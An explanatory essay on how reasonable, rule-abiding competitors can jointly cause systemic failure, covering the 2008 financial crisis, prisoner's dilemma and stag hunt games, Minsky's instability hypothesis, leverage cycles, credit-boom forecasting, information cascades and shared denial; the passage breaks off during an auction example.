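# How rational competitors can cause a collective failure without individual wrongdoing

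## The claim and the ideas behind it

A system of competing organisations can fail as a whole even though each member acts reasonably on its own terms and breaks no rule. Economists use this argument to explain banking crises, and accident researchers use a version of it to explain disasters at competent organisations. More recently, writers on AI have applied it to companies competing to build the most capable systems. If the argument is right about a given failure, replacing the people in charge would not remove its cause.

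The best-known short statement of this claim came out of the 2008 financial crisis. On 5 November 2008 (Hodgson, 2009, *Letter to the Queen*), Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics and, during a briefing on the crisis, asked why nobody had noticed it. Luis Garicano, then director of research in the School's management department, answered that at every stage someone had relied on somebody else and that "everyone thought they were doing the right thing", according to Hello! (2008).

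In June 2009 the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on the question with economists, officials, politicians and journalists. Its convenors, the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy, summarised the discussion the following month in a letter to the Queen, *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009). They wrote that "everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit", and that by the usual measures people were often doing it well. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. But risk managers mostly calculated the risk of particular loans and instruments, and no single authority had jurisdiction over how those risks connected. Each risk may rightly have looked small, but "the risk to the system as a whole was vast".

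Besley and Hennessy are much harsher elsewhere in the same letter, where they write of "wishful thinking combined with hubris", a psychology of denial, and a generation of bankers and financiers who deceived themselves. The word "seemed" in their most quoted sentence matters because they did not find that everyone had reasoned well.

### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims, and each can be true or false separately:

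- each participant reasoned well;
- each participant kept the rules;
- the whole failed because of how the participants' choices combined.

Bankers who fool themselves but obey every regulation can still bring down a financial system through the combined effect of their actions. A lender who commits fraud may reason shrewdly, so the amount of fraud before 2008 is evidence about whether lenders followed the rules, not about how well they reasoned. A war may ruin banks that were both prudent and lawful, but then the war caused the failure, not the combination of the banks' choices.

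For 2008, the claim about combination seems the best supported. In January 2009, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave members of parliament an example, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Examination of Witnesses (Questions 680-699)* (2009). A bank that runs short of capital (its owners' money, which absorbs losses) sensibly protects itself by cutting its lending. If every bank does so at once, borrowers across the economy lose their credit and the whole economy gets into trouble. His example suggests a rough test for any supposed case of combination, which is whether the same choice would have been harmless if only one participant had made it.

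The fact that everyone followed the rules means less if the rules were inadequate. Goodhart thought well of Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital then in use, as a check on the risks of a single bank. But he called it "totally and completely insufficient" for the system, because it did not deal with the risks that banks create together. Willem Buiter, who gave evidence beside him, added that countries had lowered their regulatory standards to attract financial business. A bank could comply fully with such rules and still contribute to the crisis. Whether that bank did anything wrong depends on what counts as wrongdoing.

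The claim that everyone reasoned well is the most doubtful of the three. Besley and Hennessy attributed the outcome mainly to a failure of collective imagination, though they acknowledged that many people had issued warnings. In the UK Parliament transcript, Goodhart more bluntly dismissed the idea that warnings were missing as "pure nonsense". He said central banks knew that markets were underpricing risk but lacked the instruments and the willingness to act. Hodgson and nine other economists blamed their own profession in a rival letter to the Queen in August 2009. They said universities had trained economists narrowly in mathematical technique and had taught a "highly questionable belief in universal 'rationality'". They nonetheless accepted that experts had lost sight of the system as a whole. These accounts differ on what people knew and how well they reasoned, but none gives reason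 to doubt that the parts of the system combined badly.

### What "rational" can mean

Some of that disagreement comes from the word "rational", which writers on crises use in at least three ways. In the strictest sense, a rational person has correct beliefs about the situation and makes the choice that best serves their goals. In a looser sense, the person makes the best choice given beliefs that turn out to be mistaken. In the loosest sense, an observer can see why a tired, hopeful or frightened person made the choice, even if it wasn't a good one given that person's own beliefs.

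Work on the American mortgage market illustrates the looser use. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen set out 12 facts that they think refute the popular story that financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They argue that borrowers and investors made logical decisions based on beliefs about house prices that turned out to be far too optimistic. If a buyer expects prices to keep rising, a large loan against a house looks safe, because the buyer can sell at a profit or borrow again.

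Whether that counts as good reasoning depends on where the forecast came from. A demanding standard of rationality requires people to gather as much evidence as the stakes justify and believe what it best supports, as well as to choose sensibly given their beliefs. One lender may study decades of house prices and still draw the wrong conclusion, while another never looks at the data. Both then choose sensibly given what they believe, but only the first has a good claim to have reasoned well.

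The mechanisms that can produce a collective failure do not all require the same kind of rationality. Some work even when everyone sees the situation correctly, because each participant's incentives conflict with the common good. A lending boom based on a false forecast requires only that people choose sensibly given their mistaken beliefs. Understandable behaviour may be enough for a team to gradually stop worrying about a fault because it has not yet caused an accident. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of failures inside organisations, similarly distinguishes failures that arise because people do not want to act in the organisation's interest from those that arise because people lack the information to do so. The distinction affects the remedy, since better information does little for people who already know the danger and have reason to carry on.

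### Systemic risk, external cost and equilibrium

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, as opposed to the risk that one member fails. The two risks can move in opposite directions. In Goodhart's example, each bank becomes safer by cutting its loans, but the system becomes more fragile.

An external cost is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The usual example is a shared pasture, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 worth of damage to the grass. The ten share the damage equally, so the owner bears 3 and has a net gain of 7. The other nine bear the remaining 27, which is the external cost. Each herdsman can calculate this correctly and add a cow. When all ten do so, each earns 10, bears 30 in damage and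 ends up 20 worse off.

The remedy is to limit grazing rather than end it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the herdsmen as a group may do best when far fewer than all of them hold back, since unused grass benefits nobody. Buiter made a similar point about banks in the UK Parliament transcript. If regulators forced banks to hold enough cash-like assets for the worst possible day, banks could no longer usefully turn short-term deposits into long-term loans. The problem is risk beyond the level that people would choose if they bore its full cost.

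An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone, whether or not the outcome is good. The overgrazed pasture is an equilibrium because a herdsman who removes one cow gives up 10 in income and saves himself only 3 in damage.

### A game in which trust is not enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument precise. Suppose two firms are developing the same risky product. Each can be careful, which takes longer, or rush. In each cell below, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's; higher is better.

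| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If Firm B rushes, Firm A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Either way, Firm A gets 1 more by rushing, and the same is true for Firm B. So both firms rush, which is the only equilibrium, and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

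In the table, whenever one firm switches from care to rushing, it gains 1 and imposes an external cost of 2 on its rival.

Firm A does better to rush even if it trusts Firm B to be careful. Let *p* be Firm A's estimate of the probability that Firm B will be careful. Firm A can then expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from being careful, and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from rushing. Rushing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of *p*, even when Firm A is certain that Firm B will be careful. A bad collective result is therefore possible even when everyone is strictly rational and nobody holds a false belief or misjudges a risk.

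### A game in which trust is enough

If we swap the 3 and the 4, a firm does best when both firms are careful. This could happen if customers buy the product only when neither firm has had an accident.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Firm A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The game has two equilibria. If both firms are careful, a firm that switches to rushing sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. If both rush, a firm that switches to care sees its payoff drop from 2 to 1.

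Firm A's expected result from care is now 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and from rushing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A firm that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful should therefore be careful too, and if both think so, neither needs a threat or a contract to stay careful. But if each firm expects the other to rush, both rush, which confirms their expectations and leaves each with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had been careful.

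How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) uses a version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag is worth 4, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if a hunter is more than 75 percent sure that the other will hunt it too. A cautious player who thinks the odds are even will hunt hare.

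The number of competitors also matters. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose the payoffs stay as in the table, one rushing rival spoils the result for the careful firms, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful. With six rivals, the chance that all of them are careful is about 53 percent, just high enough to justify care. With seven, it falls to about 48 percent, and a rational firm rushes even though it thinks each rival is very likely to be careful.

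### From one game to the other

Competitors usually meet more than once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game, because in a repeated game each move can affect what the other player does next.

Skyrms works through the effect with the same payoffs as the first table. If each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Two firms that each stay careful until the other rushes can expect 7.5 each. A firm that always rushes against such a rival can expect 7, from 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, so starting out careful is now the better choice against a careful rival. Against a firm that always rushes, however, a firm that starts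 out careful can expect only 4, while one that always rushes can expect 5. Repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which starting out careful is the better choice only if a firm is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same.

That improvement holds only if there is at least an even chance of another round and each firm can see what the other did. The prospect of later rounds offers less protection against a failure so large that the competitors would not survive it.

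A group can also stay in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. Skyrms found that a population of hare hunters tends to keep hunting hare when its members meet at random and copy whatever has worked best, because the first few to try for a stag mostly find no partner. But if hunters can choose their partners, and change partners faster than they change habits, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the rest gradually imitate them.

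Both tables also leave out everyone who is not a player. Borrowers, employees and taxpayers have no move in a game between two banks, but they bear part of the loss when the banking system fails. If rushing harmed only outsiders like these, both firms might prefer to rush together. They would then face no dilemma, and more trust between them would not help the people harmed.

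## How good years lead to more borrowing

In the games in the previous section, each firm can be careful or rush, and the danger of rushing is fixed from the start. In finance, the danger can build up gradually because things have gone well. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity change the way firms, households and banks borrow, until the economy magnifies disturbances it would once have absorbed. His theory explains recurring booms and busts without relying on an outside shock, such as a war.

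### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups by comparing their income with the payments they owe:

- a *hedge* borrower has enough income to pay the interest and repay the debt;
- a *speculative* borrower has enough to pay the interest but not to repay the debt, and so needs a new loan whenever an old one falls due;
- a *Ponzi* borrower does not have enough even for the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

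Banks are speculative borrowers by this definition, because they constantly replace old short-term debts with new ones. (Minsky's text calls them hedge units, which looks like a slip.) Ponzi borrowers are named after a famous swindler, but they need not be dishonest, because the definition concerns only cash. For example, someone who openly borrows to hold an empty plot of land until its price rises is a Ponzi borrower.

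Suppose a company owns a building that brings in 10 a year, and loans cost 5 percent. If it owes 40 and repays 4 a year, it pays 6 in the first year, including interest, so it is a hedge borrower. If it owes 120, all due in three years, it can pay the 6 in annual interest but cannot save 120 in time, so it is a speculative borrower. If it owes 220, the interest alone is 11, so the debt grows every year. A lender would normally agree to that only if it expected the building to rise in value.

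Suppose the interest rate on all these debts rises to 9 percent. The company that owes 40 pays 7.6 and carries on. The company that owes 120 must pay 10.8 in interest, which is more than its income, so it becomes a Ponzi borrower without changing anything it does. Minsky expected this to happen when the authorities tighten credit to fight inflation in an economy with many speculative borrowers. Existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose their net worth. Borrowers short of cash then have to sell assets, and asset prices are likely to collapse.

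### Why calm changes borrowing

Minsky claimed that an economy with mostly hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. He also claimed that prolonged prosperity turns the first kind of economy into the second. In his 1992 paper, he wrote less about why this happens than about its consequences, but the paper does contain the parts of an explanation.

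In the simplest version of Minsky's model, total profits in any period equal total investment, roughly because one firm's spending on buildings and machines is another firm's income. When firms borrow more to invest, they therefore raise total profits, which firms use to pay their debts. As long as investment stays high, most borrowers pay on time, and a bank that reviews its past loans finds few bad ones, which seems to justify easier terms.

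Banks also have a reason to offer those terms. Minsky called them "merchants of debt", who profit by inventing new kinds of loans and new ways to fund them. AIER, an American think tank, emphasizes mood more in its account of the theory. The longer the market does well, the more optimistic decision-makers become, until hedge firms borrow more than they should.

Borrowers can have good reason to take on more debt even if they haven't become more optimistic. Leverage is the value of someone's assets divided by their own capital, so it rises with borrowing. Suppose an asset worth 100 earns 8 a year and loans cost 5 percent. A firm that buys it entirely with its own money earns 8 percent. A firm that puts in 10 and borrows 90 pays 4.5 in interest and keeps 3.5, a return of 35 percent on its capital. If the asset loses 2 instead, the cautious firm loses 2 percent of its capital, while the leveraged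 firm, which still has to pay interest, loses 65 percent. But in a run of good years only the 8 and 35 percent returns appear in the accounts, and the cautious firm's managers have to explain why their return is less than a quarter of their rival's.

### How a small gain leads to a large purchase

A bank may also borrow more just to keep its leverage constant. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) works through an example of a bank that aims for leverage of 10.

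| | Securities | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Prices rise by 1% | 101 | 90 | 11 | 9.2 |
| The bank borrows 9 and buys | 110 | 99 | 11 | 10 |
| The securities lose 1 in value | 109 | 99 | 10 | 10.9 |
| The bank sells 9 and repays debt | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

When prices rise by 1 percent, the debt stays the same and the whole gain goes to the owners. Capital rises from 10 to 11, and leverage falls to about 9.2. To bring leverage back to 10, the bank borrows *D* and spends it on securities, so that (101 + *D*)/11 = 10. This gives *D* = 9, so a gain of 1 leads to a purchase of 9. When the securities later lose 1 in value, the owners bear the whole loss, leverage rises to 10.9, and the bank has to sell 9 to bring it back to 10.

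A bank with a target leverage of *L* buys *L* − 1 of assets for every 1 it gains, and sells the same amount for every 1 it loses. At a leverage of 20, it would buy or sell 19.

One bank's purchase of 9 has no noticeable effect on a large market. But if many banks follow the same rule, their buying pushes prices up, which gives them all more capital. Suppose that when banks buy 9 apiece, the value of each bank's holdings rises by 0.5. Each bank then buys another 4.5, which raises the value of its holdings by another 0.25 and leads it to buy 2.25 more, and so on. Each bank's purchases eventually total 18 instead of 9. If the first round had raised the value of each bank's holdings by 1 or more, the buying would not die out on its own.

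This is a clear case of combination by the test from Goodhart's example, because the rule would be harmless if only one bank followed it. No bank has to be greedy or mistaken about prices. Adrian and Shin call such rules "readily understandable" from each institution's point of view, but note that an institution might not consider the effects on the whole system.

Their evidence comes from American data for 1963 to 2006. When the value of households' assets rose, their leverage fell, as happens when people do not borrow against the gain. Commercial banks seemed to aim for constant leverage, like the bank in the example. The leverage of securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, rose when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank, a pattern economists call procyclical. After a gain of 1, such a dealer buys more than 9, because its target leverage rises too.

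Adrian and Shin found the same pattern in the quarterly accounts of five investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, up to the start of 2008. The banks adjusted mainly through repos, which are very short-term loans backed by securities. However, the selling half of the example fits 1998 better than the early part of the later crisis. In late 1998, after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed, most of the banks sharply cut their assets and leverage. By the first quarter of 2008 they had not made similar cuts, although mortgage losses had already reduced their capital.

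The link from banks' borrowing back to market prices is harder to measure. Using weekly data, Adrian and Shin found that growth in dealers' repos helped forecast the next week's change in the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices. Adding repo growth raised the share of the variation their model explained from 4.9 to 9 percent. This supports the idea that banks' borrowing affects markets, but most of the weekly movement had other causes.

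### Calm markets and easier terms

Adrian and Shin trace procyclical leverage to the way banks measure risk. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a bank will exceed only rarely, for example 1 percent of the time. Suppose a bank holds capital equal to its value-at-risk. If the estimate is 10 for every 100 of assets, the bank's leverage is 10. If markets become calmer and the estimate falls to 5, the bank can hold twice as many assets with the same capital, and its leverage rises to 20. The bank has kept to its risk limit, since its capital still covers the estimated loss.

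In general, leverage equals 1/(*λV*), where *V* is the value-at-risk per unit of assets and *λ* is the capital the bank holds per unit of value-at-risk. Leverage therefore rises whenever measured risk falls, unless the bank increases *λ*.

At the five investment banks, the ratio of value-at-risk to capital was fairly steady from 2001 until 2007, as it would be under such a rule. But leverage was also fairly steady, except at Goldman Sachs, where it rose markedly. The rule explains how calm markets can raise leverage, but those years are weak evidence that they steadily raised it at these banks.

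Lenders can make a similar calculation about their borrowers. In *The Leverage Cycle*, Geanakoplos (2010) presents a theory in which changes in the collateral that lenders demand drive booms and crashes. Collateral is property that a lender can take if the borrower does not pay. In his example, a buyer who borrows $80 against a $100 house has to put in the other $20, called the margin, and has leverage of 5. He assumes that the lender can take the house but nothing else the borrower owns, so the lender's safety depends on how far the price of the house might fall.

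A lender who wants protection against a 20 percent fall in price will lend $80 on a $100 house. After years of small price movements, the same lender may think that protection against a 5 percent fall is enough and lend $95, which raises the buyer's leverage from 5 to 20. A buyer with $20 could previously afford one house and can now afford four. As buyers compete for the same houses, prices rise, which makes existing loans look even safer.

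Lenders who become nervous can raise margins abruptly. An investor who holds $100 of securities with $5 of capital has a 5 percent margin. If the lender raises it back to 20 percent and applies the new margin to existing loans, the investor has to find another $15 or sell $75 of securities, even if their price has not moved. *Booms, Busts, and the Leverage Cycle* (2009) describes a Wall Street Journal profile reporting that, after Long-Term Capital Management failed, a lender suddenly demanded more margin from an investment fund in which Geanakoplos was a partner. The partners scrambled to sell securities, and the fund nearly collapsed.

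The blog post *the leverage cycle* (2013) summarises the view that collateral terms are separate from interest rates and often just as important to the economy. A central bank that watches only interest rates could therefore miss a large change in how easily people can borrow. Risk Magazine's *Leverage Cycle* (2024) accepts that greed and irrationality contribute to bubbles, but only as part of the explanation, because leverage magnifies their effects.

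### Do credit booms come before crises?

If these theories are right, crises should be more common after periods of rapid borrowing. Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, tested this with annual data on bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, leaving out the world wars and their aftermath. They identified 79 major banking crises and asked whether inflation-adjusted loan growth over the previous five years helped predict them.

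Loan growth helped predict crises. In an average year, a country had just under a 4 percent chance of a crisis. Loan growth one standard deviation above average, or about 7 percentage points a year over five years, raised that chance by about 2.8 percentage points. Growth two years earlier was the best predictor. The money supply was a weaker predictor, especially after the Second World War, when bank lending began to grow much faster than the money supply.

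Schularick and Taylor judged the forecasts by the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen year before a crisis than to a randomly chosen ordinary year. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Their main model scored 0.717. When they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data, it scored 0.646, which is better than chance but leaves many errors.

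Schularick and Taylor also found that crises remained costly after the war, despite deposit insurance and much more active central banks. Output in the years after a postwar crisis fell about 8 percent below its trend, compared with about 4 percent before the war. One possible reason is that the financial system had become much larger and more leveraged. They leave open how far the expectation of government rescue encouraged that growth. Minsky had noticed that government support makes a repeat of the early 1930s less likely but may also feed inflation in good times.

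Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found a much stronger warning sign by combining credit with asset prices. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country enters the "red zone" when its three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of all observations and its asset price growth is in the top third. They paired business credit with share prices, and household credit with house prices. The table gives the percentage of business credit cases in which a crisis began within three years.

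| | Share price growth in lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit growth in middle fifth | 4.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Credit growth in highest fifth | 19.3 | 19.4 | 45.3 |

Rapid growth in share prices was not very dangerous when credit grew at a normal rate. Rapid credit growth without a share price boom was more dangerous, and the two together were more than twice as dangerous as rapid credit growth alone. For households, the red-zone figure was 36.8 percent. The figure was about 7 percent when neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast.

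Researchers could have chosen these thresholds with the 2008 crisis in view, so Greenwood and colleagues repeated the work with thresholds that used only information available at the time. The increase in crisis risk fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. Ending the data in 2000 barely changed the business result and strengthened the household one. The household signal did not work in developing countries, but the sample there was small.

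Booms abroad mattered too. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Greenwood and colleagues' model, which includes this global overheating, put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37 percent, and a crisis came in 2008. The model used data from that crisis, so no one could have made this forecast in 2007. Still, the result suggests that a country whose own lenders are cautious can face considerable danger from lending elsewhere.

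### Booms that end quietly

More than half the time, a country in the business red zone had no crisis within the next three years. For countries in the household red zone, this was true 63 percent of the time. Of the crises that did occur, 36 percent began in countries that had not been in either red zone during the previous three years. Lending should also grow when an economy has more projects worth funding, so a credit boom does not by itself prove a mistake.

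Lending standards may help distinguish harmless booms from dangerous ones. Greenwood and colleagues cite an international study by Divya Kirti, published in final form in 2025, which found that rapid credit growth predicts weak economic growth when lending standards fall at the same time, but not when they hold steady. This refines the earlier results and fits Minsky's emphasis on how borrowers will pay.

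Minsky's whole account is much harder to test. Schularick and Taylor say they test only "one element" of the view associated with him. Neither they nor Greenwood and colleagues sort borrowers into hedge, speculative and Ponzi groups. Schularick and Taylor's lending data also exclude brokerage houses and loans within the financial system, so the data largely miss the investment banks whose leverage Adrian and Shin studied.

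Minsky's theory also doesn't predict when a crisis will come. Schularick and Taylor report almost no banking crises between 1945 and 1971, and a rate of about 4 percent a year after that. A supporter of Minsky can describe the quiet decades as a slow build-up of debt, but if the theory allows for a wait of 25 years, a decade without crises is little evidence against it.

Other theories predict the same sequence of boom and bust. AIER notes that the economist David Prychitko found many similarities between Minsky's hypothesis and the Austrian theory of the business cycle, which blames central banks for making credit too cheap. Greenwood and colleagues favour models in which people expect recent gains to continue and are later disappointed. The banks that Adrian and Shin describe could produce a boom without making that error. These explanations are hard to distinguish using data on total credit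 and prices, although they differ on whether the participants reasoned well.

Statistics can show when the risk of a financial crisis is unusually high, but they are much less useful for predicting its timing. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and information available at the time could have shown that the danger was well above normal. This makes it harder to defend the lenders and officials of those years on the ground that they had no warning. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis, has said that such crises are unpredictable in their cause, timing and severity. He is largely right about timing, since even in the business red zone the chance of a crisis in the next year was only 13 percent. An individual lender who saw the warning would still have known that a crisis in the coming year was unlikely, and that stopping early would mean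 giving up profits to competitors.

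## How optimistic beliefs spread

Before 2008, most American lenders, investors and home buyers expected house prices to keep rising. Independent forecasting mistakes should mostly cancel out, because some people will be too hopeful and others too gloomy. A boom needs many people to be too hopeful at once, or the hopeful ones to do most of the buying. Economists and philosophers have described several ways this can happen, some of which require no bad reasoning.

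### Expecting recent gains to continue

Surveys suggest that investors often extrapolate, meaning they expect recent changes to continue. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of investors. They found that investors expected the highest returns after share prices had risen, when standard financial models tend to predict low returns.

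Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, explain such forecasts with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified. People who use this shortcut judge how likely something is by how typical it seems. When they make a forecast, they give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. In simple cases, the rule is:

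forecast = new rational forecast + *θ* × (new rational forecast − old rational forecast)

The number *θ* measures how much a person overreacts to news, and a rational person has a *θ* of zero. Suppose good news raises the rational forecast of house price growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. Someone with a *θ* of 1 will forecast 6 percent. If there is no further news, the rational forecast stays at 4 percent and this person's forecast drops back to 4 as well, so optimism can fade without any bad news.

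In the model, lenders charge risky borrowers too little extra interest after good news, and the extra charge later rises predictably. The same rule leads people to neglect risk. When good news makes a crash less likely, they overestimate how much the risk has fallen.

This route does require an error, which is to overreact to good news. A lender is right to become more hopeful after years of rising prices and few defaults, but can become too hopeful. People can make this error together without any contact, because they are all reacting to the same news. If they then borrow and buy, they push prices up, which gives everyone more good news.

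### Copying other people's choices

People who do not overreact to news may still learn from what others do. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which such learning can lead a whole crowd to the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, one person after another reasonably copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence.

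Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a new kind of mortgage security, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each investor's private research gives the right answer two times in three. Investors can see what earlier investors chose but not what their research found. An investor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own research.

The first investor follows her own research because she has nothing else to go on. The second also follows his own, because if his finding conflicts with her choice, the evidence is evenly balanced. So either both invest, neither does, or only one does.

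| Research by the first two investors | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone after them chooses correctly |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out, and the third investor starts afresh |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone after them chooses wrongly |

If the first two investors buy, the third can infer that both had favourable findings. If her own finding is unfavourable, it cancels out only one of theirs, so she should still buy. The fourth investor knows that the third would have bought regardless of her finding, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was in, so he also buys, as does everyone after him.

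A cascade starts when the first two investors make the same choice. Both are wrong in 1/9 of cases and both are right in 4/9. If they disagree, the next two investors face the same odds, so the crowd settles on the wrong choice one time in five. By the time ten investors have chosen, the chance that no cascade has started is less than 2 percent.

The exact figure depends on what an undecided investor does. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that he is equally likely to choose either way. The crowd then goes wrong two times in seven, because the second investor may repeat the first one's mistake even when his own research was right.

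Everyone in this example reasons correctly. An investor who joins a cascade is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if she relied only on her own research. But if 101 investors had pooled their findings and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. An investor who copies others improves her own chances but imposes a negative externality on later investors, who get no new evidence from her decision.

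A cascade is also fragile, so opinion can change quickly after fairly minor news. Even after a thousand people have bought, their purchases reflect only as much evidence as the first two agreeing investors had. One contrary public report, as reliable as a single investor's research, is therefore enough to make the next investor with an unfavourable finding decline to buy.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly chose one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark balls and one light ball. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from the chosen urn, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and was paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave someone good reason to ignore their own ball, and some settled on the wrong urn. However,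 people who followed the majority would often have made the same guesses, so the result does not show that participants worked out the probabilities.

Cascades are less likely in a market where prices respond quickly. When the first two investors buy, the price rises, and a third whose research is unfavourable may no longer find the security worth the money. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, notes that one might expect this to eliminate copying, although some models of financial markets still produce cascades.

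The model also assumes that people have evidence others cannot see, but in the American mortgage market much of the evidence was public. Foote and colleagues point out that issuers of mortgage securities published free monthly data on every loan, including missed payments. Cascades may have influenced how investors interpreted such data, but they cannot fully explain a forecast about house prices, whose history anyone could look up.

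### When denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models how people ignore bad news they have all seen. While they wait for the outcome of a shared project, they enjoy good prospects and suffer from bad ones. Each person can face the bad news or put it out of mind. Denial makes the wait more pleasant but leads to worse decisions.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how denial spreads. A manager owns shares in her bank and hears that its mortgage investments are probably bad. If she ignores the news, she will keep buying mortgages, which will eventually cost her 4 units. Until then, she will expect a gain of 10 units. Each unit of gain or loss she expects raises or lowers her present well-being by a third of a unit.

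Her choice depends on how her colleagues' actions will affect her.

| What her colleagues do | What she expects if she faces the news | Comfort from denial | Cost of denial | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop buying | 0 | 10/3 = 3.3 | 4 | Face the news |
| Keep buying, which costs her 6 | −6 | 16/3 = 5.3 | 4 | Deny it |
| Keep buying, which gains her 6 | 6 | 4/3 = 1.3 | 4 | Face the news |

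In the second row, she will lose 6 because of her colleagues, whatever she does. Facing the news would mean dreading a loss she cannot prevent, so she prefers not to think about it. If her colleagues reason the same way, her denial also makes denial more attractive to them. The group then has two equilibria, one in which everyone faces the news and one in which nobody does.

According to Bénabou, denial spreads when other people's denial harms you, and limits itself when their denial benefits you. In the third row, colleagues who keep buying give the manager something to look forward to, which makes the bad news easier to accept. The harm also has to be large enough. In this example, if her colleagues' buying cost her less than 2, she would face the news whatever they did. A group whose members have little effect on one another's fortunes should therefore be less prone to shared denial.

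The same reasoning suggests that denial spreads downwards in organisations. A junior employee can lose her job because of a chief executive's mistakes, while her own mistakes barely affect the chief executive. She therefore has more reason to adopt the chief executive's denial than the chief executive has to adopt hers.

Markets often work against shared denial. If other firms build too many factories, the product's price falls and building another becomes less attractive. But Bénabou argues that denial can spread in assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and new kinds of securities. If others keep overinvesting, the eventual fall in price will be larger, and an investor who already owns many of these assets will lose more. This makes further buying a worse investment, but it also makes the truth about existing holdings harder to admit, and the second effect can be stronger.

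There is good evidence that people avoid bad news. Bénabou cites two experiments in which participants who received information about how their IQ scores ranked against other people's adjusted their beliefs less fully after bad news than after good. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so revealed nothing about the participants. In another study, investors were much more likely to check their portfolios on days when the market had risen.

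The evidence for denial in whole organisations is weaker. Bénabou relies on case studies and official inquiries, and acknowledges that no formal study had yet examined denial at the level of a firm or market. After a disaster, an investigator can easily mistake an honest misjudgement for a refusal to face the facts.

Shared denial is an error by some standards of rationality but not others. Bénabou describes it as individually rational, since each person weighs the comfort of denial against its drawbacks. But people in denial hold beliefs that their evidence does not support, so by the strictest standard they have reasoned badly, even if their motive is understandable.

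### Why the most optimistic person acts

Optimistic decisions can also prevail when people are not optimistic on average. Suppose five developers estimate the value of a plot of land worth 100. Their estimates are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, so the average is right. If each bids up to their estimate in an auction, the developer who thinks the land is worth 120 wins. Bidding stops once the second most optimistic developer drops out at 110, so the winner pays about 110, or 10 too much.

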